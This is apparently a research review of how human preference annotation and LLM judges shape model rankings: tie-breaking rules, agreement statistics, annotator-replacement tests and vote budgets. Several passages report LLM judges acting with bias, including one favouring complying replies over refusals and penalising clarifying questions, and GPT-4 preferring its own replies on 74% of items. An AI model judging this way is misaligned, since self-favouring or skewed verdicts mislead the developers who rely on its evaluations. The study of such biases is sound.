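| Rule for a split pool | Items counted | Different labels | Opposite winners | Models that changed place |
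|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then tie (used for Jha's ranking) | 10,461 | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Leave the item out | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 10,461 | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 10,461 | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 10,461 | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 9.2% and 2.5% figures refer to the same items. If a split counts as a tie, a pool has a winner only when both its annotators chose the same reply, so the two pools can have opposite winners only on items where both were unanimous. About 265 items have opposite winners, which is 9.2% of 2,885 and 2.5% of 10,461.

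Under the rule in the top row, about 3,100 items have opposite winners, and the rule created most of these conflicts. For example, if both crowd workers chose B and the two experts split between A and B, the rule records A for the experts. The item then counts as a reversal even though three of the four people preferred B.

Only the rule in the bottom row, "A, then tie, then B", changed the ranking. Jha included it as a hypothetical and attributes the change to the imbalance in the dataset's labels, which favour B over A by 1.78 to 1. The reverse rule, "B, then tie, then A", did not change the ranking. So even a ranking based on thousands of items can depend on a tie-breaking rule that favours one position.

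### Would a longer ranking survive?

The test included only six models, and the gap between the top two was large, at 11.1 percentage points. The remaining gaps, from top to bottom, were 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Replacing the experts' labels with the crowd workers' changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' changes in win rate has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If that difference follows a bell curve, the two models that were 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping. The chance falls to 5% when models are about 4.3 points apart.

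Jha then calculated what would happen if more models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates. The bottom row shows the result of the same formula for the top two models alone.

| Number of models | 6 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between neighbours, in points | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance that some model changes place | 28% | 86% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Chance that the top two swap | 6% | 20% | 34% | 44% |

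The figures for ten or more models are extrapolated from six, on the assumption that the pool affects each model independently and by about as much as it did in MultiPref. "Some model changes place" is also easy to satisfy in a long ranking, because even a swap between the 37th and 38th models counts. The bottom row is a better guide to whether a different model would win.

Jha supports the extrapolation with a check on the real data. Resampling the MultiPref items changed the ranking 28.2% of the time, almost exactly what the formula gives for six models. However, the formula's 28% assumes even gaps of four points, and with the actual gaps it gives about 61%. The close match is therefore partly a coincidence, and the 86% for ten models is a rough estimate. Regardless of that estimate, a two-point shift in a win rate matters more when the models are one point apart than when they are ten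 apart.

### LLM judges on contested items

Developers often use an LLM judge to pick the winners, so it matters what the judge does when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues measured how often such a judge picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Human votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
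| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Each reply had a strong supporter | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often on diverging items as on items with high agreement. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when preferences are likely to diverge. That seems too strict for diverging items with a 3–1 vote, where the judge can name the response most annotators preferred. On HelpSteer2, the judge named a winner less often when preferences diverged. The bottom row is better evidence for their argument, because there the judge named a winner at least as often as on items with high agreement.

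A judge that picks a winner when annotators disagree does little harm to a ranking if its choices favour each model about equally. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge's choices favoured certain kinds of reply. When annotators disagreed and one reply complied with a request while the other refused, the complying reply won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Between two refusals, the judge favoured those that suggested a solution, which won 74% of the time. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won only 22% of the time.

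If a company decided that its chatbot should refuse whenever some users would consider an answer unsafe, these win rates imply that the judge would count most of those refusals as losses. The win rates alone don't show whether the judge's choices differed from the majority's, because most annotators may also have preferred the complying replies.

The judge also gave lower scores to replies that asked clarifying questions. On a set of underspecified prompts, these replies averaged 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for replies that covered several possible meanings.

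Zhang and colleagues then looked for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judges replies to real user prompts. They used their classifier for diverging preferences to rank the prompts by how divisive five leading models' replies were likely to be, and read the top 50, about 5% of the benchmark. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. Another eight prompts were underspecified. On six of those, a model asked for clarification, and that model lost in five.

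The benchmark has about 1,000 prompts, so a model that refused all 21 requests and lost each time would score about one point lower than if it had won half of them. That difference is small, but it is larger than the gap between two of the models in Jha's ranking. The 95% that the researchers did not read may include more such prompts. They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, but those benchmarks would then no longer test how models handle contested requests.

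#### Which people the judge resembles

Jha tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on whose labels serve as the reference. Three open models each judged 2,500 MultiPref items, and Jha compared their answers with the majority labels of both annotator pools.

| Judge | Matches experts | Matches crowd workers | Reverses its choice when the replies swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
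| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three matched the crowd workers more often, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. These figures exclude items on which the judge's answer depended on the order of the replies. In Jha's planned main analysis, which kept every item, the gaps were 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three could have been due to chance. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowd workers' tastes from their training data, but did not test this.

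The order of the replies and the format of the answer mattered more than the pool. When Jha asked one judge for a bare number instead of a short structured answer, its judgment stayed the same on only 47.2% of 500 items.

### How a judge can seem to match people better than people do

Researchers often defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with the human majority at least as well as people agree with one another. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, explain why even a poor judge can do this. Suppose two people disagree on a yes-or-no question. They have zero agreement on that item, but a third answer must match one of them, even if it comes from a coin flip. The more such items a dataset contains, the better a random judge compares with the people.

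They found the same pattern with a real model, Claude 3 Sonnet, on a task where each item had five human labels for whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the majority label and the model's label, which suggests the model was as good as a person. On the 16% of items with the most disagreement, the model's alpha with the majority was 0.37, compared with 0.04 among the people. On the 58% where all five people agreed, it was 0.83, compared with 1.00 among the people.

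The human figures in this comparison depend partly on how the researchers sorted the items. People's agreement on unanimous items is 1.00 by definition, so no judge could exceed it. The model's errors on these items are more informative. It contradicted the unanimous answer 11% of the time, and these errors are the hardest to excuse as differences of opinion. The overall figure of 0.72 does not show them separately.

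For chatbot preferences, Elangovan and colleagues used MT-Bench items that had at least three human votes, with GPT-4, an older model, as the judge. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Models compared | Items | People with one another | Judge with the majority | Judge with one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | 52 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 | 36 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
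| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 38 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

In all three rows, the judge agreed with the majority more often than people agreed with one another, but in two of them it agreed with a single person less often than people did. The samples are small, but this pattern is expected because a majority vote averages out individual slips. If 80% of a pool prefers the same reply, a typical annotator matches another person 68% of the time and the majority of three others 74% of the time. A judge no better than that annotator would therefore appear to beat people when scored against the majority.

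*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* removes this advantage in its main results by comparing models with one person at a time. Three researchers and 13 language models applied the same written definitions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61. All but the weakest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against individual researchers on those tasks, so most models were close to the human level but not clearly above it.

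A model can still score higher than the researchers without averaging. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was only 0.28, while all but the weakest model scored between 0.29 and 0.44 against individuals. This can happen if a model makes fewer idiosyncratic choices than a person does.

Like the LLM judges in UPHELD, the models did worse on contested items. On the more reliable tasks, they matched one researcher about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when the other two disagreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* attributes such disagreement to ambiguity in the text or the definitions, and a further experiment is consistent with this. After the researchers clarified the definitions for one task, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Preference judgments often lack such definitions.

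### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

A fair comparison gives the person and the judge the same reference, as leave-one-out scoring does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result:

1. Several people and the LLM label the same items, usually 50 to 100.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. On each item, whoever matches more of the remaining people wins, either the LLM or the person set aside. If they match equally many, the item is a draw.
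3. The researcher tests whether the LLM does at least as well as that person, after allowing a margin because LLM labels are cheaper. The suggested margin is 20 percentage points if the annotators are experts, 15 if they are trained workers and 10 if they are crowd workers.
4. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests.
5. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

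The same labels can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the margin. Suppose that over 100 items the LLM wins 18, the person wins 22 and 60 are draws, so the LLM is four points behind. With a margin of 20 points, the LLM succeeds against this person, because a true deficit of 20 points would rarely produce such a close result (p < 0.01). With a margin of 10 points it fails, because the data can't rule out a deficit that large (p = 0.17).

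Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators. If there are only two, setting one aside leaves a single person as the reference. The test then checks only whether the LLM resembles that person more than the other annotator does, so one person's unusual taste can decide the outcome. With three or more, at least two people remain, which gives some evidence of what the group agrees on.

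In the experiments, none of the six LLMs passed on MT-Bench when given only the basic instructions. These models, including GPT-4o, are now outdated. The MT-Bench data also had only about two annotators per item, so the reference was usually one person.

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed answer options, the ideal judge under the test always gives the annotators' majority answer. This makes sense when the goal is one label per item, but such a judge would never give the minority's answer, even when the annotators split almost evenly.

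A generous margin is also risky when annotators often disagree. With three annotators and no ties, an item is a draw whenever the remaining two disagree. If 80% of the pool prefers the same reply on every item, a judge that flips a coin would trail a typical annotator by 18 points, which is within the 20-point margin for experts. This judge would pass if the researcher collected enough items. Calderon and colleagues warn that results are less reliable when annotators agree poorly and recommend a smaller margin in that case.

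#### When no two items have the same annotators

The alternative annotator test requires a record of who cast each vote, and each person must label enough items to be compared with the LLM. But preference data often comes from many people who each judge only a few items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version of the test that works without shared annotators or any record of who voted.

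The new test measures how agreement changes when the LLM takes one person's place, instead of comparing the LLM with each person. The researcher draws a random sample of items and three human votes for each, then replaces one of the three with the LLM's answer and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how much the difference varies by chance. The LLM passes if alpha falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

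Human disagreement is defined as one minus alpha, and the default margin is a tenth of that. For MultiPref, Omar and colleagues report an alpha of 0.28 among people, so the margin is about 0.07. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33 on average, while using Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, lowered it to 0.12.

The coin-flipping judge would fail this test. In the pool where 80% prefer the same reply, replacing one of three people with a coin would lower alpha from 0.36 to 0.12, and this drop of 0.24 exceeds the margin of about 0.06. In simulations, a random judge never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. MultiPref meets that condition, but most of their datasets of preferences about generated images, video and speech do not.

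Omar and colleagues checked the test on one dataset with known answers, in which people identify objects in images. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as a typical person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. The test can't be checked this way on preferences that have no correct answer.

The new test still needs at least three human votes per item, and about 100 items are often enough. It still favours the majority. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed when the votes came from the whole pool of annotators. When Omar and colleagues required them to pass separately within each of 13 demographic groups, only one did, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. For studies that need to preserve differences of opinion, Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which an LLM fails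 if it raises agreement too much.

Neither test measures win rates, and a judge that matches people better on single items can still be further from their overall result. In the MT-Bench comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the human majority preferred GPT-4 on 53% of the 38 items, and Claude 3 Sonnet preferred it on 45%. GPT-4 preferred its own replies on 74%, although its alpha with the human majority was higher than Sonnet's (0.27 against 0.20). With so few items, the difference may be partly luck, but it is what one would expect if GPT-4's errors mostly favoured its own replies while Sonnet's mostly cancelled out.

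## How many annotators are needed, and what should a study report?

A developer who can pay for 3,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 3,000 items, three on each of 1,000, or five on each of 600. The best choice depends on what the developer wants to learn.

### One vote per item for a win rate

Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer model X to model Y, counting every vote equally. The estimate is uncertain because X does better on some items than on others, and because people disagree about the same item. With N items and K votes on each:

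variance = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / N

The between-item variance is the variance of the share preferring X, as in the earlier formula for pairwise agreement. The within-item variance measures how much votes differ on the same item. Adding votes per item reduces only the within-item part, while adding items reduces both parts.

Suppose the models are equally good overall, there are no ties, and on each item 80% of the pool prefers the same reply. The share preferring X is then 80% on half the items and 20% on the other half. The between-item variance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the within-item variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

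| Design | Variance | Standard error of the win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 items, 1 vote each | (0.09 + 0.16) / 3,000 | 0.91 points | ±1.8 points |
| 1,000 items, 3 votes each | (0.09 + 0.053) / 1,000 | 1.20 points | ±2.3 points |
| 600 items, 5 votes each | (0.09 + 0.032) / 600 | 1.43 points | ±2.8 points |

Three votes on each of 1,000 items give an estimate only as precise as one vote on each of about 1,740 items, so a developer could get the same precision with over 40% fewer votes by collecting one per item.

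Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for comparing the accuracy of two classifiers that each sort items into two classes. The result applies to two reward models or LLM judges that must each choose A or B, if the correct answer is the one most of the pool would give. With a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically and found the same for small budgets.

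Their simplest argument is that, for the same total number of votes, collecting one vote per item always helps more than taking the majority of three. Majority voting makes the labels more accurate, which widens the better classifier's expected lead by a factor of at most 1.5. Spreading the same votes over three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

The theorem can fail when annotators share a bias with the weaker classifier. Suppose two LLM judges choose different replies on 100 items, and the better judge is right on 58. A single vote is right 95% of the time where the weaker judge is right, but only 80% of the time where it is wrong, perhaps because length sways both that judge and some annotators. Single votes would then agree with the better judge on an average of 48.5 items, so the better judge would look worse. The majority of three votes would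 agree with it on an average of 52.3.

Agreement also can't be measured with one vote per item, but a developer can solve this by collecting a second vote on a random subset. With 2,600 single-vote items and 200 two-vote items, the standard error of the win rate in the example rises only from 0.91 to 0.93 points, and the 200 pairs of votes measure agreement to within about 6.5 points. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels on a small initial sample to find ambiguities and improve the instructions before the main collection.

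### The cost of items and the habits of annotators

The variance formula treats new items as free. In practice, someone has to find or write each prompt, and sometimes an expert has to check it. If a new item costs c times as much as a vote, the most precise design for a given amount of money has about this many votes per item:

K = √(c × within-item variance / between-item variance)

In the example, if an item costs as much as five votes, K = √(5 × 0.16 / 0.09), or about three votes per item. K rises with the cost of an item, so a team that pays scriptwriters for its conversations has more reason to collect several votes on each than a team that reuses logged prompts.

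The formula also assumes that votes on different items are independent, but one annotator usually judges many items. Suppose that annotators' habits, such as a liking for model X's longer replies, make their chances of voting for X vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If 30 people cast the 3,000 single votes, their habits add about 0.05² / 30 = 0.000083 to the variance, which doubles the variance and raises the standard error from 0.91 to 1.29 points. If 300 people cast ten votes each, the standard error is 0.96 points. Giving the same 30 people more items would not reduce the variance due to their habits.

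*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about training reward models. With a fixed number of annotators, some error remains no matter how many examples each one labels.

Adding annotators can make results worse if the analysis has to estimate something about each of them. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that when LLM judges made few comparisons in total, dividing them among more judges could make the ranking worse, because the estimates for each judge became noisier. More judges improved the ranking when there were plenty of comparisons.

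### Why some studies recommend 100 annotators per item

A developer who wants to know how opinion divides on each item needs many more votes. If the annotator pool is evenly split, the estimated share preferring A has a standard error of 22 percentage points with 5 votes, 8 points with 40 votes, and 5 points with 100 votes.

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models to predict the distribution of people's answers about whether one sentence follows from another. About ten annotators per item produced most of the improvement in matching the distributions. Learning which items divide people required about 20 to 50 annotators per item. The polarization estimates discussed earlier became steady within that range, at about 20.

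In recent simulations, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, concluded that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many measures, and that as many as 100 can be worthwhile. Also using simulations, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the best number of responses per item depends mainly on the measure. For measures that used only the most common response to each item, one or two responses per item usually worked best on real datasets. Measures that compared whole distributions of responses usually did best with more than ten.

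Both studies treated the votes on each item as coming from new people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. Their main dataset was DICES, in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They simulated repeated evaluations by resampling the real ratings:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations and annotators, allowing repeats, and use those annotators' ratings as the human reference.
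2. Draw annotators again for the same conversations. Their ratings stand in for model A, which therefore answers just as people do.
3. Do the same for model B, but randomly alter 30% of its ratings.
4. Measure how much closer A's ratings are to the reference than B's.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times, then do it with A's and B's ratings randomly mixed to see how large a difference chance would produce.

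The models in this simulation resemble LLM judges because they rate conversations instead of writing replies. A good design should reliably detect that model A matches people's ratings better than model B does.

The researchers ran the simulation in two ways. One drew new annotators for each conversation, and the other used the same annotators for every conversation, which preserved each person's habits. The table shows the smallest total number of human ratings that produced a significant result (p < 0.05), and the number of ratings per conversation that gave the lowest p-value at that total.

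| Measure of the match with people | New annotators each time | Same annotators throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between distributions | 40 per conversation, 1,000 in total (p = 0.020) | 100 per conversation, 1,000 in total (p = 0.032) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, another gap between distributions | 40 per conversation, 1,000 in total (p = 0.026) | 100 per conversation, 1,000 in total (p = 0.037) |
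| Accuracy against the most common answer | 40 per conversation, 5,000 in total (p = 0.019) | 40 per conversation, 5,000 in total (p = 0.045) |

When each conversation has new annotators, an unusually strict person affects only one conversation, and differences in strictness average out across the sample. But if the same people rate everything, a strict person lowers the safety ratings throughout, and adding conversations doesn't help. The evaluation needs more people, and in this design each of them must rate every conversation. The rise from 40 to 100 therefore partly reflects a need for more annotators overall, which a developer could also meet by having many people each judge a few items.

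When the researchers altered only 20% of model B's ratings, the best number for the average gap rose from 80 to 100, and the total needed rose from 1,000 to 2,500. They tried nothing above 100, so the best number could be higher.

With 1,000 ratings and 100 annotators per conversation, the evaluation covers only ten conversations. That is enough in the simulation because model B's errors occur at random across conversations. Real models often fail on particular kinds of request, and ten conversations could easily include none of those requests.

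The best number also depends on the simulation and the statistic. For accuracy on DICES, *Forest vs Tree* found that one vote per item was best, whereas the later study found that 40 was best, even with new annotators each time. For one measure of the gap between distributions on DICES, *Forest vs Tree* obtained the lowest p-value with 80 votes per item but the narrowest confidence interval with seven. Its researchers did not collect new data to check their recommendations, which they said would have exceeded their budget.

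These numbers far exceed the usual three to five mainly because they are meant for estimating the distribution of opinion on an item. According to *Forest vs Tree*, the convention comes from research on labels for machine learning, not on evaluation. Three to five votes are often enough to choose a label, but they give a very poor estimate of that distribution. A developer who only wants a win rate has no reason to collect 100 votes per item.

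### Adding votes only where people split

Developers can save votes by starting with two or three per item and adding more only where people disagree. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes two versions of this approach for labelling images. In one, the developer collects labels on each image until the estimated confidence passes a threshold or the number of labels reaches a cap, which prevents a few hard images from using up the budget. In the other, every image gets one label, and each further label goes to the image whose label is most uncertain at that point.

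A developer can safely stop collecting votes once the remaining ones could not change the winner. *EMS* (2026) applies this rule to votes by AI agents, starting with just over half of the planned number. With five planned votes, a developer would collect three and stop if they all matched. If 80% of the annotator pool prefers the same reply, this takes an average of 3.6 votes instead of five.

*How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026), which also studies votes from a model, distinguishes this rule from checking the count after every vote and declaring a winner as soon as the lead is large enough. Repeated checking needs a stricter threshold because a lead has more opportunities to arise by chance. Suppose a pool is evenly divided and the developer calls a preference clear when one reply leads by three votes. The developer would find such a lead 51% of the time by checking once after nine votes,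 and 68% of the time by checking after every vote up to the ninth.

Stopping early also hides some disagreement, but the measured agreement can be too high or too low, depending on the calculation. Suppose that on every item, 80% of the pool prefers one reply, so two randomly chosen annotators agree 68% of the time. The developer collects two votes per item and adds a third if they differ.

| How the developer calculates agreement | Result |
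|---|---|
| First two votes on every item | 68% |
| Agreement on each item, averaged over items | 79% |
| All pairs of votes, pooled | 61% |

Averaging agreement over items gives too high a figure because some disagreement is hidden, while pooling all pairs of votes gives too low a figure because each split item contributes three pairs and each matching item only one.

A win rate can be distorted too. Suppose 90% of people prefer model X's reply on half the items, and 40% do on the other half. X's true share of preferences is 65%, but pooling all the votes would give 63.4% on average, because annotators split more often on the second half, so those items receive more third votes. Calculating both win rates and agreement from only the first two votes on each item avoids these biases. The developer can still use the third vote to settle the label.

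The same problem arises when the number of votes varies for practical reasons. *Social Signal Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from video and audio, used three annotators per clip in some batches and four in others. It acknowledges that its measures of disagreement don't correct for this, so support for labels is not directly comparable across clips.

### What published studies leave out

Readers can't correct for any of this if a study omits the number of votes. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how natural language processing researchers describe human annotation in *Who Annotates in NLP?*. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025. About 13% of the tasks asked people to compare or rank things, as in preference evaluation.

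Papers usually reported how they recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks) and how many items they annotated (86.0%). They reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% of tasks and their training for 18.7%.

The appendix has more on votes and disagreement. Papers did not report the number of annotators per item for 938 tasks (35%). This omission rose from 31% of tasks in 2018–2021 to 37% in 2022–2025, even as reporting improved overall. For 2,030 tasks (76%), the model recorded no method of resolving disagreements. Majority voting was the most common recorded method, with 336 tasks, while 14 tasks kept the votes as a distribution.

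Some of these gaps are harmless. A task with one annotator per item has no disagreements to resolve, and the "no method" category also includes studies that averaged ratings. About 60% of tasks had no agreement statistic, but no such statistic would apply to some of them, such as writing tasks. The appendix lists an agreement *value* as reported for more than 99% of tasks, which can't be right if 60% had no statistic. That figure probably counts entries such as "not reported" as values.

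On a test set of 72 tasks, the entry the model extracted for annotators per item matched the researchers' agreed answer 69% of the time. Two researchers working separately matched each other about as often (68%), which suggests that many papers are unclear on this point. Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers by searching for words such as "annotator", so the reporting rates they found may be higher than in the field as a whole.

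Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less than studies that built datasets, and more often omitted recruitment, pay, training and quality control. This gap persisted throughout the period. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call for much more detail in evaluation studies because human judgments often support the studies' central claims. They recommend that every paper report, among other things, the number of annotators per item, how the researchers trained the annotators and controlled quality, and where to find the guidelines.

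### What a reader needs to judge a result

Suppose a study reports only that model X beat model Y with a win rate of 54%. A better report would also say that three people judged each of 1,000 items and had to choose one reply, and it would show how their votes split.

| Votes | Items won by X | Items won by Y |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 290 | 230 |
| 2–1 | 250 | 230 |

A reader can work out from these four numbers that X won 54% of the majority labels but 53.3% of the votes, and that two annotators agreed 68% of the time. Ignoring differences in annotators' habits, the 95% confidence interval for X's share of the votes runs from about 51% to 56%. If ten people cast all 3,000 votes, and their habits varied as much as in the earlier example, the interval would be about 49% to 57%, and X's lead could be due to chance. The reader therefore also needs to know how many people took part, who they were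 and how the researchers recruited and instructed them.

If annotators could call a tie, the study should report how many did, how the win rate counts ties, and how it handled items without a majority. These details matter because, in Jha's results, one tie-breaking rule changed the ranks of four of six models. A study that dropped items or votes should report how many, why, and what agreement was before filtering. If some items received extra votes, it should also report the rule for adding them.

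Studies should also publish the individual votes, with an anonymous code for each annotator. Without the codes, readers can't tell whether the dissent on 100 items came from 100 people or from one. Pandita and colleagues needed such codes to model annotators' habits and note that public benchmarks often omit them.
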